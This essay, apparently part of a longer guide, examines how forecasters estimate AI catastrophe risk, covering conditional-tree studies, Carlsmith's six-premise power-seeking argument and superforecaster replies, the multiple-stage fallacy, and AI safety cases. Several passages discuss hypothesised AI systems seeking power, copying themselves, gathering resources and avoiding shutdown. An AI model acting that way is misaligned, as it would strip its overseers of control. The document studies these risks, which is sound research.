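Suppose a jump raises the chance of an incident from 0.2 to 0.7, and an incident raises the chance of regulation from 0.2 to 0.7. Each link has an effect of 0.5, but the jump raises the chance of regulation by only 0.25, from 0.30 to 0.55, because some jumps lead to no incident and some regulation would have come anyway. A third link of the same strength would reduce the effect to 0.125. These effects are differences between two probabilities, not the probability that every event in the chain happens.

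### Learning that B happened and making B happen

Hospitals' purchases of security software are a sign of attacks, not a cause, just as a falling barometer is a sign of a storm. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes P(C|B) for the probability of C when we learn that B happened, and P(C|do(B)) for its probability when someone makes B happen.

The two can differ even when B causes C. Suppose that, in the table, the probability of a jump is 0.5. If we learn that there has been an incident, we should put the chance of regulation at 0.475. But if an incident happened for a reason unrelated to jumps, such as a technician's mistake, the chance would be 0.55. The first number is lower because learning of an incident raises the probability of a jump from 0.5 to 0.75, and jumps make regulation less likely.

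Surveys about AI usually ask for the first kind of number. Readers can easily mistake the answers for the second kind, which a government needs when deciding whether to prevent B.

### The conditional-trees study

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a method for finding the events that would most change people's estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. It defines such an extinction as the human population falling below 5,000 with AI as a direct cause.

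Between May 2022 and October 2023, researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, people chosen for their unusually accurate record on short-range questions. In about an hour, each person gave a probability of extinction and then named events that would change it, usually at three successive dates. Each event had to have at least a 10% chance of happening, though this could be conditional on the previous event. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions precise enough to settle later.

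Eight superforecasters then judged the questions, first spending about a minute on each. For a selection, they spent about 20 minutes per question estimating how likely the event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened. McCaslin and colleagues scored each question by its value of information, or how much a forecaster expects to learn from the answer. If C is the event and U is extinction, the score is

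P(C) × D[P(U|C), P(U)] + P(¬C) × D[P(U|¬C), P(U)]

where D measures how far the new probability is from the old one. An event that would change someone's mind completely scores low if it will almost certainly not happen. The results are percentages of the highest possible score, which a question would get if its answer settled whether extinction would occur.

McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with 10 popular ones from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold Markets. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all 10 popular questions. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average (p = .025). For later dates they were 11 times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = .10).

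The ninefold advantage is over a low baseline, and the average interview question for 2030 scored only 1.2% of the maximum. The website questions were easy to beat because people pick them for being interesting, not for what they reveal about extinction. Selection also favoured the interview questions, since most of the 13 were chosen for scoring well in an earlier round, often with the same superforecasters.

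Several other limits apply:

- There were few judges, and some results rest on one of them. The highest-scoring question for 2030 owed its place among the superforecasters to one person, who thought the event had a 0.5% chance but would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%.
- The superforecasters all thought extinction unlikely and the experts were mostly worried about it, so nobody can tell whether the two groups differed because of their training or their views.
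- Staff who stood in for the experts in the first round predicted their answers badly. A question picked at random from the bottom half came second among the experts' questions for 2030.
- The scores record how people expect to change their minds. Nobody can check whether they do until the answers come in.

The links were also not necessarily causal, since McCaslin and colleagues say they did not limit the trees to causal relationships or probe for causes in the interviews. One question was whether, by 2070, there would still be no AI system that was both generally capable and aligned (meaning that it reliably does what people intend). The experts thought the lack of such a system would make extinction more likely. The superforecasters thought on average that it would make extinction less likely, perhaps because they took it as a sign that nobody had built generally capable AI at all.

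The formula for the score can't distinguish signs from causes either. *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* (Molly, 2025) provides code for the same quantity, which statisticians call mutual information. Mutual information is symmetric, so a barometer reading provides as much information about a storm as the storm does about the reading.

In one part of the study, the superforecasters estimated the chance of extinction for all 16 combinations of four events, instead of judging each event separately. This avoided the mistake of assuming that B screens off A. Their average estimate rose from 0.94% to 6.21% if experts agreed that cheap pathogens capable of causing extinction were feasible, and if AI also caused more than a million deaths without an effective response. This method takes much more work, since each additional event doubles the number of combinations.

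### The adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes one that the same institute ran in April and May 2023 with 11 participants who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

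The sceptics and the worried group barely converged. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six people who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers or the public had begun to take the risk seriously.

The participants also looked for events by 2030 that would bring the two sides closer. One of the best was an independent evaluator finding that AI models could copy themselves, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Knowing whether this had happened would narrow the gap between a typical pair by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

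For the worried group, the most informative event before 2030 was at least three of five named alignment researchers saying that their own estimates of the risk had halved. The group's median estimate would be 6% if that happened and 32% if it didn't. The researchers' statements would be a sign of lower risk and not a cause of it, because paying them to announce lower estimates would not make anyone safer. Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most participants answered all the questions this way, by considering what they would learn about the world from the event. For example, AI regulation might reduce the risk, but it might also be a sign that AI had become alarming enough for governments to act. A forecaster who becomes more worried on hearing of a new law may still think that the law reduces the risk.

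The two groups also disagreed about theoretical arguments with several steps. The worried participants gave them more weight, while the sceptics doubted that they were much use for predicting the future. One reader, commenting on a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, suggested that this difference might come from the positions the groups were defending, because anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen. Another answered that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whoever has to make them. The institute lists as an open question whether people who trust such arguments make better or worse forecasts.

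### The warning-shot puzzle

A warning shot is an incident that shows how dangerous AI could be without being a final catastrophe. One question in the conditional-trees study was about AI systems taking away people's ability to do ordinary things by 2030. For example, AI might keep at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or freeze the assets of 1% of its population for more than a year. On average, the experts thought such an event would make extinction 1.9 times as likely as they currently estimate.

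Will Aldred, who read the online summary of *Conditional Trees* (2024) by the Forecasting Research Institute, Tegan and colleagues, found this surprising. He agreed that a warning shot would probably mean AI was more dangerous than people had thought. But he thought it could also push governments and companies to take the danger seriously, and so reduce the risk overall. He didn't think it was obvious which effect would be larger.

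Avital Morris, one of the researchers, offered three possible explanations. Only five experts answered this question, which is a very small sample. Those experts might also have thought that this particular kind of incident would provoke little reaction, or would be hard to recover from. Finally, the adversarial collaboration had asked about "escalating warning shots", in which AI causes two disasters within a few years, the second with a much higher threshold for deaths or damage. Many of the same people were in the worried group there, and that question made the group less worried, mostly for Aldred's reason.

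The full results from the adversarial collaboration are less tidy. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about escalating warning shots twice, with the same thresholds for deaths and damage:

| Time spent on the forecast | Median risk if the disasters happen | Median risk if they don't | More worried if they happen | Less worried if they happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 10 minutes | 37% | 23% | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
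| About an hour | 17% | 23% | 3 of 7 | 4 of 7 |

Morris's reply describes only the one-hour forecasts. The 10-minute forecasts agree with the experts in the conditional-trees study, so the different kind of incident can't fully explain the contradiction. Perhaps people with more time were more likely to think about how governments would react. The one-hour version also clarified which disasters counted, which may have changed how people pictured them. The difference between the two sets of forecasts may also be chance, since one person changing sides would have reversed the majority in the second row.

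The sceptics' median risk estimate was about 0.1% if the disasters did not happen, and rose to 0.32% in one version and 1.3% in the other if they did. The sceptics had expected AI to do little harm by 2030 and society to respond well to any harm it did, so two large disasters would contradict both beliefs. But one sceptic, whom the report calls James, compared humanity to an immune system and said that an AI doing something bad would not be enough to raise his estimate, because people would react to it.

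None of these numbers shows whether a warning shot would make people safer. To learn what forecasters think about that, one could ask them to imagine the world just before an incident and, with AI equally dangerous in both cases, estimate the risk if the incident happens and if it is averted by luck. The difference would be their estimate of the incident's effect. Determining whether real incidents have led governments to act would require separate evidence about governments.

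### Evidence that a link is causal

A plausible mechanism is usually the first evidence a writer offers, but it is weak evidence on its own. The boulder case has a plausible mechanism at each step, yet A does not lead to C. A reader should also look for mechanisms that connect A to C without going through B, especially ones that work in the opposite direction.

Interventions provide stronger evidence. Researchers can randomly choose which novices get an AI model and which get only ordinary tools, then compare how well the two groups do on a realistic task. If the groups are large enough, any sizeable difference is probably due to the model. Such experiments suit the early links of many causal chains, but researchers can't randomly assign disasters or laws to countries.

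For those links, the next best evidence comes from cases that differ mostly by luck. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, in *Hit or Miss?* (2009), compared countries where an assassin killed the leader with countries where an assassin tried and failed. A bullet often misses by chance, so the two groups should otherwise be similar. They found a move to democracy was 13 percentage points more likely after an autocrat's assassination than after a failed attempt. One could also compare governments after a cyberattack that shut down hospitals with governments after an attack that failed because of an error in its code.

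The best way to test a whole chain is to compare how often C occurs in cases with A and cases without it, whatever happened in between, because this captures every route from A to C. This comparison is hard to make for jumps in AI capability because there have been few of them, and a new model usually affects many countries at about the same time, which leaves no unaffected group to compare.

When there is only one case, political scientists often use process tracing. They look within the case for evidence they would expect under one explanation but not another. Stephen Van Evera's *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997) describes four kinds of test, which differ in how much a pass supports the explanation and how much a failure counts against it. The table applies them to the invented claim that an attack on hospitals led a government to license AI models. The probabilities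 are also invented, starting with a 50% belief in the claim.

| Test | Example of evidence | Chance of finding it if the claim is true / false | Belief if found | Belief if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Newspapers wrote more about AI after the attack | 60% / 45% | 57% | 42% |
| Hoop | Ministers knew about the attack before they chose licensing | 95% / 40% | 70% | 8% |
| Smoking gun | Private minutes show a minister dropping her opposition because of the attack | 20% / 1% | 95% | 45% |
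| Doubly decisive | Complete records show that the cabinet rejected licensing, then approved it citing only the attack | 95% / 2% | 98% | 5% |

Failing a hoop test rules out an explanation, but passing one gives it only weak support. Finding a smoking gun, such as the private minutes, strongly supports an explanation, but not finding one means little, because few governments keep or release such frank minutes. The figures are valid only if the researcher looked properly and would have seen the evidence if it existed. A minister's public speech about the attack would be much weaker evidence than the private minutes, since ministers who had already decided on licensing would have reason to mention the attack.

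Process tracing can establish that this attack led to this law, but it cannot by itself show that jumps in capability generally make laws more likely. In the earlier table, 24 of every 100 jumps lead to an incident and then to regulation. A researcher could correctly trace many of those 24 cases even though jumps reduce the chance of regulation overall. To discover that, the researcher would also have to study the jumps that no law followed and the laws that governments passed without a jump.

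## Putting probabilities on the links and multiplying them

Anyone who wants a single number for a whole chain has to multiply conditional probabilities. For three events, the chain rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

Each further event adds another factor, the probability of that event if everything earlier in the list has happened. This rule is a theorem and holds whether or not the events cause one another. People usually go wrong by using a probability that doesn't assume all the earlier events. Suppose the chance of a jump in the invented figures on AI capability is 0.5. The chance of a jump, an incident and then regulation is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.12. A writer who knew only that regulation follows 47.5% of all incidents would use 0.475 instead of 0.4 and get 0.14. The 47.5% is higher because it includes incidents without a jump, after which governments regulate more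 often.

### Carlsmith's six numbers

Carlsmith applied the rule to his six premises about AI systems that seek power:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

Each premise is conditional on the earlier ones, so the 40% for the fifth is Carlsmith's estimate of the chance that AI permanently disempowers humanity in a world where AI systems that people failed to align have already done more than a trillion dollars of damage. It is not his overall estimate of that chance. He thought a world with that much damage would be in serious trouble, but pointed out that a trillion dollars is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.

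Small changes to the individual probabilities can change the product a lot. Adding 10 percentage points to each, with the last capped at 100%, raises the result from 5% to 13%. Subtracting 10 points from each lowers it to under 2%. Carlsmith's later move to above 10% therefore didn't require a large change in his estimate for any single premise. When he entered low and high estimates for all the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he said that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood.

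He also tried a version with three premises, to which he gave 65%, 35% and 20%. These multiply to 4.6%. Strictly, this should be no lower than the first result, since any future that satisfies all six premises also satisfies the three broader ones. The difference is too small to matter with numbers this rough, but merging steps is a useful check, because if it lowers the answer substantially, at least one estimate must be wrong.

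Carlsmith said he would add perhaps one or two percentage points for alternative routes, such as someone building dangerous systems out of curiosity without a strong incentive.

### What the superforecasters answered

In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters to review the argument. They first worked alone, then questioned one another's views on a shared platform. They could revise their answers in a final round in May. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* reports their median answers. His employer, Open Philanthropy, paid for the exercise.

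| Premise, assuming the earlier ones | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 | Carlsmith's number divided by theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The AI systems are possible and affordable | 65% | 80% | 0.8 |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 0.9 |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 40% | 58% | 0.7 |
| 4. Some seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 2.6 |
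| 5. Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% | 8 |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 2.4 |
| All six multiplied | 5.1% | 0.2% | 25 |

The superforecasters gave the first three premises a joint probability of 42%, compared with Carlsmith's 21%. The 25-fold overall gap therefore comes entirely from the last three premises, and mostly from the fifth. If they had given the fifth premise his probability, the gap would have been about threefold. A debate about how soon AI will become powerful would miss their main disagreement, which is whether people could regain control after a very expensive failure.

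The sixth premise is partly a moral question, as Carlsmith noted, because it depends on how bad a world run by AI systems would be. Without it, the two estimates of what will happen are 5.4% and 0.5%, which still differ by a factor of about ten.

When the superforecasters directly estimated the probability that all six premises were true, their median was 1%, five times the product of their medians for the separate premises. Multiplying may have made their answers too low, but a product of medians can also differ from the median of each person's product when everyone is consistent. Suppose three people judge two premises. One gives 50% and 10%, another gives 10% and 50%, and the last gives 10% and 10%. Their own products are 5%, 5% and 1%, so the median product is 5%. The median for each premise is 10%, and these multiply to 1%. Checking whether individuals were inconsistent requires comparing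 each person's direct answer with that person's own product.

The same group gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, if AGI exists by 2070. They put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 40%, which implies a 2.4% chance that AGI exists by then and such a catastrophe follows by 2200. This is higher than the 1% but doesn't contradict it, because the question allows 130 more years and doesn't require the disaster to satisfy Carlsmith's premises. Quoting either number as "what superforecasters think about AI risk" without the question would be misleading.

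Carlsmith changed his own estimate only a little. He didn't find the written arguments persuasive, and he was unsure how much to trust the forecasters' numbers on questions so far ahead, where their record is less proven. He said their numbers had still made him somewhat more sceptical of his own view.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued that people who split an event into many stages and multiply tend to get an answer that is much too low. He called this the multiple-stage fallacy and described three causes:

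- People don't condition enough on the earlier stages. They imagine the later ones from today's point of view, although a world that had already passed several unlikely stages would have given them reason to change their minds about much else.
- People are reluctant to give extreme probabilities. An answer of 80% feels more modest than 99%, even where 99% is right.
- People treat the listed stages as the only way to reach the result, and so overlook the alternative routes.

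The reluctance to give probabilities near 100% causes large errors in a long list. If someone divides an event into 24 stages and gives each a confident-sounding 95%, the product is 0.95²⁴ = 0.29. If the event really has a 90% chance, the stages would have to average about 99.6% each, and few people would give that number 24 times in a row.

Yudkowsky's main example was Nate Silver, the founder of the forecasting website FiveThirtyEight. In August 2015 Silver described six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination, including closer scrutiny, the first state votes and the collection of delegates. Giving Trump a 50% chance at each stage produces 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. Gizmodo reports that Silver put the chance at 2% on a podcast that month. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* later quoted him admitting that "we basically got the Republican race wrong".

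A 2% event sometimes happens, so Trump's win doesn't prove that the forecast was bad. The problem is the assumption that surviving one stage would tell us nothing about the next. Suppose there was a 20% chance that Trump was a much stronger candidate than he seemed. Let a strong candidate survive each stage with a probability of 90% and a weak one with 40%. The chance of passing the first stage is still 50%:

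0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5

But the chance of passing all six is

0.2 × 0.9⁶ + 0.8 × 0.4⁶ ≈ 0.11

This is seven times Silver's product because weak candidates mostly drop out early, so each success makes it more likely that the candidate is strong. In this example, the conditional probabilities for the six stages are 50%, 58%, 68%, 77%, 83% and 87%. The figures are invented, so they can't establish the right forecast for August 2015, but they show that a forecaster could reasonably give 50% for the first stage and still be badly wrong to use it for the other five.

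Forecasters also had time to correct the mistake. Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose* argues that a forecaster could have recognised Trump as a serious contender at some point between July 2015 and January 2016. It says FiveThirtyEight committed itself to a wrong path with the six-stage theory. On the figures above, a forecaster should have raised Trump's chance of the nomination from 11% to 38% after he passed two stages, and to 72% after four.

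Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the same complaint about Carlsmith's argument in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He wrote that people who try to sound reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ whatever the subject, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the method.

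Soares gave the three-premise version 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He then quickly filled in the six-premise version and got 69%, and he took the difference as a sign that he had fallen for the fallacy himself. But the difference is fairly small. On three premises, Soares gets 77% and Carlsmith gets 5%. The fallacy should affect both men in much the same way there, so most of their disagreement is about AI.

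### Why people still multiply

If the conditional probabilities are right, the chain rule guarantees that their product is the probability that every link holds, however many links there are. The charge of fallacy applies to the numbers people put in, and to the habit of treating the product as the probability of the conclusion.

Estimating a claim's probability without splitting it into steps can also mislead. Carlsmith notes that an argument with very few premises can hide how many conditions its conclusion depends on. Somebody who directly forecasts "governments will license AI models and attacks will fall" may overlook that the licences have to cover foreign models. People also often judge a detailed story more probable than one of its parts, a mistake known as the conjunction fallacy. A bias in multiplication therefore doesn't show that a direct guess would be better.

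In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith said that some claims really are conjunctive, such as a prediction that somebody will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. It would be wrong to dismiss the low product for that prediction as a fallacy. For other claims, he recommended making whatever connects the stages a separate premise. In Trump's case, that means estimating how likely he is to be an unusually effective campaigner, and then his chances both if he is and if he isn't. The calculation with strong and weak candidates uses this method.

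An equivalent for AI is harder to find. Carlsmith suggested that very fast AI progress or general incompetence in government might link several of his premises, but he saw no obvious reason why the difficulty of aligning AI should depend on how soon companies can build it. He did accept one connection, through the people making the predictions. If their early claims came true, a listener should trust their later ones more, especially if the early claims were surprising. Correctly predicting that companies would want useful AI, for example, doesn't show much insight into whether governments could stop a dangerous system.

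A reader can keep the alternative routes separate by writing

P(C) = P(chain) + P(not chain) × P(C|not chain)

where C is the conclusion and "chain" means that every listed premise is true and leads to C. On Carlsmith's numbers, an extra one or two percentage points means a chance of 1–2% that AI systems seeking power cause a catastrophe by 2070 in the worlds where at least one premise is false. Someone who thinks he has missed important routes should dispute that number and say which routes they are.

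### Lists of things that could go wrong

Soares's larger objection was that Carlsmith had listed the conditions for the wrong outcome. Carlsmith asks what must happen for AI to cause a disaster, so each doubt lowers the estimated probability of disaster. Soares thinks that several things must go right for humanity to survive, and that a failure in any of them could be fatal. This kind of argument is disjunctive, meaning that any one of several conditions is enough for the conclusion.

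Soares illustrated this with a case for surviving until 2070. People would need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research culture that takes the problem seriously and handles it competently. Somebody trying to be modest might give these 50%, 75% and 60% (not his own numbers, Soares said), which makes the chance of survival 22.5%. Rewriting Carlsmith's argument in positive terms, as "we will be fine if any of these six things is false", would not answer his objection, because it is the same argument and gives the same 5% risk.

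Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive even if not all three conditions held. For example, a competent response might take less than 20 years. If survival is certain when all three hold and has a 30% chance otherwise, the total probability of survival is 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.3, or about 46%, roughly twice the original 22.5%. Soares's three "needs" omit other routes to survival, a flaw similar to the omission of other routes to disaster in Carlsmith's premises.

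Listing separate dangers can have the opposite effect and inflate an estimate. If a writer names six independent ways for something to go wrong and gives each a 50% chance, the probability that at least one happens is 63/64, or 98%. Ten independent dangers at 10% each make a total risk of 65%. But dangers on such lists are seldom independent. If all ten require an AI system that seeks power, and there is a 15% chance that anyone builds one, the total can't exceed 15%, however many more such dangers the writer lists. People rarely publish these calculations, but a phrase such as "there are many ways this could go wrong" can have the same effect without giving readers a number to check.

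Soares's advice to write a conjunctive case for each side and then reconcile them is probably the most useful suggestion in the exchange. Someone who gives 5% to Carlsmith's six premises and 22.5% to the three conditions for survival has left 72.5% unexplained. That remainder may include both survival and disaster by other routes, and dividing it between them forces the person to think about futures that neither list describes.

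### Whether splitting a question improves the estimate

Psychologists have tested decomposition mostly on quantities, such as how much of a product a country buys each year. A person can guess the total directly, or estimate the number of buyers and the average amount each buys, then multiply the two.

In *Judgmental Decomposition: When Does It Work?* (1994), Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong reanalysed two earlier studies and ran new experiments in which 280 people made 1,078 estimates for 10 problems. Decomposition helped when the answer was an extreme number that people were very unsure about, but it often made estimates of more familiar quantities worse. In *Divide and Conquer?* (1993), Max Henrion, Gregory Fischer and Theresa Mullin asked people for ranges of probable values as well as best guesses. They found that decomposition didn't make people more accurate or better at judging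 how unsure they should be. In a review for the handbook *Principles of Forecasting* (2001), MacGregor recommended decomposition mainly when uncertainty is high and a direct guess is likely to be poor.

These findings may not carry over to questions about AI, even though those questions involve plenty of uncertainty, because the experiments multiplied quantities rather than probabilities. Someone who guesses too many buyers may also guess too few purchases per buyer, and the errors partly cancel. If people shy away from high probabilities, their errors all make the product too low. Six stages that each deserve 90% give a product of 53%, but estimating each at 80% gives 26%. The experiments also used questions with known answers, while nobody can yet score estimates of what AI will do by 2070, so there is no direct evidence that decomposition improves them.

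Putting probabilities on the links helps people find out where they disagree, as the table of premises shows, even if the product is inaccurate. For the estimate itself, it seems safest to write down a direct answer before multiplying, split the question in at least two different ways, and look for the reason when the results differ.

### When each number is itself uncertain

A forecaster may hesitate to give any single number for a premise. For example, the chance that an AI system escapes control may be 10% if one theory of how AI learns is right and 90% if another is. Let X and Y be two such uncertain numbers in a chain. Then

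E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y] + Cov(X,Y)

where E means the average and the covariance, Cov, is positive if X and Y tend to be high together. When they are independent, the covariance is zero and the average of the product is the product of the averages. Being unsure about the inputs then makes no difference to the final probability.

Suppose X and Y are each equally likely to be 10% or 90%. If they are independent, the four equally likely products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their average is 25%, the same as 50% × 50%. If both numbers depend on the same theory, so that both are 10% or both are 90%, the only possible products are 1% and 81%, and the average rises to 41%. Positive correlation raises the average product, as it did for Trump.

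An essay entered for a 2022 prize on AI forecasting reached a very different conclusion, that taking uncertainty seriously reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe to about 1.6%. It used a survey of 42 readers of three online forums, 14 of whom considered themselves experts to some degree. All 42 answered six questions modelled on Carlsmith's premises, assuming that somebody builds AGI. A computer then made 5,000 artificial forecasts, each time picking one person's answer at random for each question and multiplying the six answers.

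About half of these forecasts were below 3%, while around 5% were 50% or more. The forecasts really are lopsided, because one very low answer makes the whole product low and no other answer can exceed 100% to offset it. But the average of the 5,000 forecasts was about 9.7%, the same as the product of the average answers to the six questions, so the uncertainty hadn't lowered the average. The essay got 1.6% by summarising the forecasts with the geometric mean of their odds, which gives very low forecasts much more influence than the average does.

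The geometric mean of the odds is the wrong average for betting on an event. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a machine has a 1% or a 50% chance of breaking down. Over many trials, it will break down 25.5% of the time. The geometric mean of the odds gives 9%, and an insurer who based premiums on that probability would lose money.

There are respectable arguments for using the method to combine several experts' forecasts of the same event. The essay instead used it on artificial forecasts, each of which could contain answers from six people who disagreed with one another. Mixing answers this way removes any tendency for the same person to give high probabilities to all the premises. If one person gives 20% to each of six premises and another gives 90% to each, their products are 0.006% and 53%, which average 27%. If the computer mixes their answers freely, the average falls to 0.55⁶, or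 2.8%. The essay did look for correlations between people's answers and judged them too weak to change its conclusion. Even so, the 9.7% is a fairer summary of its data than the 1.6%, and both figures depend on who answered the survey.

The essay was right that a single average can hide something important. Knowing that the risk is either 1% or 50% would be valuable if researchers could find out which before a government had to act. But the spread of survey answers shows only that people disagree, not that there is a discoverable fact that would settle the matter.

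### The chance that the argument is wrong

All these calculations assume that the argument itself is sound. The philosophers Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg examined what happens without that assumption in *Probing the Improbable* (2008), which discusses fears that particle physics experiments might cause a disaster. A safety report gives the probability of disaster on the condition that the report's own argument is correct. If X is the disaster and S means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

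P(X) = P(X|S) × P(S) + P(X|¬S) × P(¬S)

Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument contains a serious mistake, and a one in 10,000 chance of disaster if it does. The chance of a disaster that the report missed because of a mistake is then one in 10 million, about a hundred times the reported risk. A more precise physics calculation would barely change the total risk, because nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

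Serious mistakes in risk assessments are too common to ignore. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), which considers how courts should treat such assessments, lists miscalculations, faulty data and uncertain assumptions as possible causes. It also cites a finding that about one in 10 articles in Nature and the British Medical Journal had flawed statistical results. Many of those flaws probably left the main conclusion intact, so 10% is too high an estimate of the chance that a careful safety argument fails completely. But the finding makes a failure rate of one in a billion hard to believe.

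The formula still permits actions that nobody can prove safe, such as dropping a pencil, so it avoids the objection that this reasoning would forbid everything. It includes the chance of disaster if the safety argument fails, and for a pencil that chance is tiny because people have dropped pencils for centuries without incident. An experiment that creates new conditions has no such record. *Probing the Improbable* also considers the possibility that its own reasoning is mistaken. If there is a 90% chance that we should simply accept the reported risk of one in a billion, the remaining 10% still makes the overall risk about 11 times the reported figure.

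For arguments about AI, the correction matters most when the product is very small. Suppose there is a 20% chance that Carlsmith's list of premises is a bad guide to the problem. If the risk in that case is between 1% and 10%, his 5% becomes between 4% and 6%. With the same 20% chance and a 5% risk if the list is a bad guide, the superforecasters' 0.2% becomes 1.2%, six times as high. This may be part of why their direct answer was higher than their product, though nobody has tested it. A reader who makes this correction should not also add a separate allowance for alternative routes, since overlooking a route is one way the list could be a bad guide.

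AI developers face the same arithmetic when they write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) studied a small part of a safety case about AI and cyberattacks, the claim that a company would detect any new type of AI-enabled attack and take its system offline within seven days. This requires the company to detect the attack within one day, update the safety case within another five, and shut the system down within one more.

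The fragment has seven components, counting the evidence for these three claims and the assumptions that connect them. Barrett and colleagues tried two ways of combining them. The product method multiplies the probabilities as if the components were independent. The other method adds up the doubt about each component and subtracts the total from 100%. Both methods require about 99.3% confidence in every component to reach 95% confidence in the fragment. With more ordinary illustrative numbers, such as 60%, 90% and 80% for the evidence behind the three claims, the product method gave 20% confidence in the fragment and the other method gave zero.

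Barrett and colleagues list independence among the assumptions of both methods, but adding up the doubts doesn't require it. The chance that at least one component fails can't exceed the sum of their separate chances of failing, however they are related. The sum therefore gives a guaranteed minimum for the chance that every component works, which is useful when the doubts are small but not when they add up to more than 100%. Multiplying the probabilities can give a result that is too high or too low if the components aren't independent. Here it may well be too low, because the same staff and budget support detection, updating and shutdown, so a company that is good at one is probably good at the others.

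Both methods also give a lower score to a developer who writes down an assumption that a rival leaves unstated, even when the system is the same. Comparing two safety cases by their final percentages would therefore reward the less thorough developer. This is the multiple-stage fallacy, except that here the low number makes a product look dangerous instead of making a disaster look unlikely.

A better way to raise confidence is to add convergent support, meaning additional arguments for the same claim. If two such arguments each have a 10% chance of failing, independently of each other, the chance that both fail is 1%. But if both rely on the same test, and there is a 5% chance that the test is misleading and both arguments fail as a result, the chance that at least one holds is at most 95%. Adding more arguments that rely on the same test won't raise that limit.

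## Why detailed scenarios and repeated judgements seem surer than they are

When a forecast is written as a story, most people judge the whole story instead of multiplying the probabilities of its steps. Because of the conjunction fallacy, they often find the story more believable as the writer adds causes and details. "A cyberattack will shut down hospitals and governments will license AI models" can seem likelier than "governments will license AI models", because the cyberattack gives governments a reason to act.

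### Forecasters and the invasion of Poland

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman tested this on 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations that year. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The gap was smaller on a question about oil, where the forecasters gave a 30% fall in American oil consumption a 0.22% chance and the same fall combined with a dramatic rise in oil prices a 0.36% chance.

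Each forecaster saw only one version of a question, so nobody knowingly ranked the longer story above the shorter one. Readers usually meet scenarios this way too, since few writers print the bare outcome next to the story. But the longer version may also have seemed likelier because it supplied a cause, involving Poland, that people who read only about a diplomatic break hadn't thought of. In that case, the answers to the short version were too low, and those to the long one may have been reasonable. Tversky and Kahneman describe a similar result, about an earthquake and a flood, as the effect of a reminder. They suspect that the oil gap was smaller because a large fall in consumption makes people think of high prices anyway.

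A reminder can't explain everything, though. In another experiment, 115 students compared the probability that a randomly chosen man had had a heart attack with the probability that he had had one and was over 55. The second can't be higher, but 58% of the students judged that it was. When the man over 55 was a different, unrelated person, only 29% made the mistake. The amount of detail was the same, so the plausible connection between age and heart attacks seems to account for much of the error.

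A reader who learns of a new cause from a scenario should raise their probability for the outcome, then give the full scenario a probability no higher than the outcome's.

The form of the question also affects how often people judge a combination to be more common than one of its parts. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65% of the students gave the second group the higher number. Only 25% did so when asked how many of 100 men belonged to each group, and 11% when they also had to estimate how many of the 100 were over 55. For an AI scenario, one could ask in how many of 100 possible futures governments license AI models, and in how many of the 100 they do so after a cyberattack. This may help less, because 100 futures are harder to picture than 100 men.

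### Lists of cases that are too long or too short

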